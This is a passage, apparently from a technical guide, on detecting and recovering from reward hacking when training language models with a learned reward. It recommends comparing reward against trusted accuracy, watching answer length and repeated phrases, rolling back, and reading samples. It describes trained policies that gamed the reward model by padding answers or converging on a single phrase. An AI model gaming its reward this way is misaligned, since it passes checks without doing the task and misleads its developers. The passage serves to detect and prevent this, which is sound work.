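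During training, the most useful measurement is the gap between the reward and a trusted score on the same answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* applies an exact verifier to every answer, which is possible only in specially built tasks. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each saved version of the policy and had GPT-4o grade the answers. A developer with an answer key can instead grade greedily decoded answers to held-out questions, which avoids the misleading early gains that Wang found on training samples.

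If each version is tested on 1,000 fresh questions and accuracy is near 50%, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points between two versions could easily be chance. Smaller samples may miss the start of a collapse. Answer length, the number of steps and the most common opening words take almost no effort to track and can give an earlier warning, since several of the failed policies converged on a single phrase or began to pad their answers.

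If the reward rises while trusted accuracy falls, the developer should stop training and return to a version of the policy from before the two diverged. Raising the KL penalty would only slow further drift. The developer can add the bad answers, correctly labeled, to the reward model's existing training data, retrain it, and then restart training from the earlier policy.

After training, the developer should choose the final version by trusted accuracy, not by reward, and measure it again on questions not used in the choice. People should then read a sample of the highest-scoring answers. They can look in the wrong answers for whatever the reward model overrated, and they need to check whether the reasoning in the right answers supports the conclusion. Where no answer key exists, this reading is the main check on the run, and the readers should give their verdicts before they see the reward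 model's scores.
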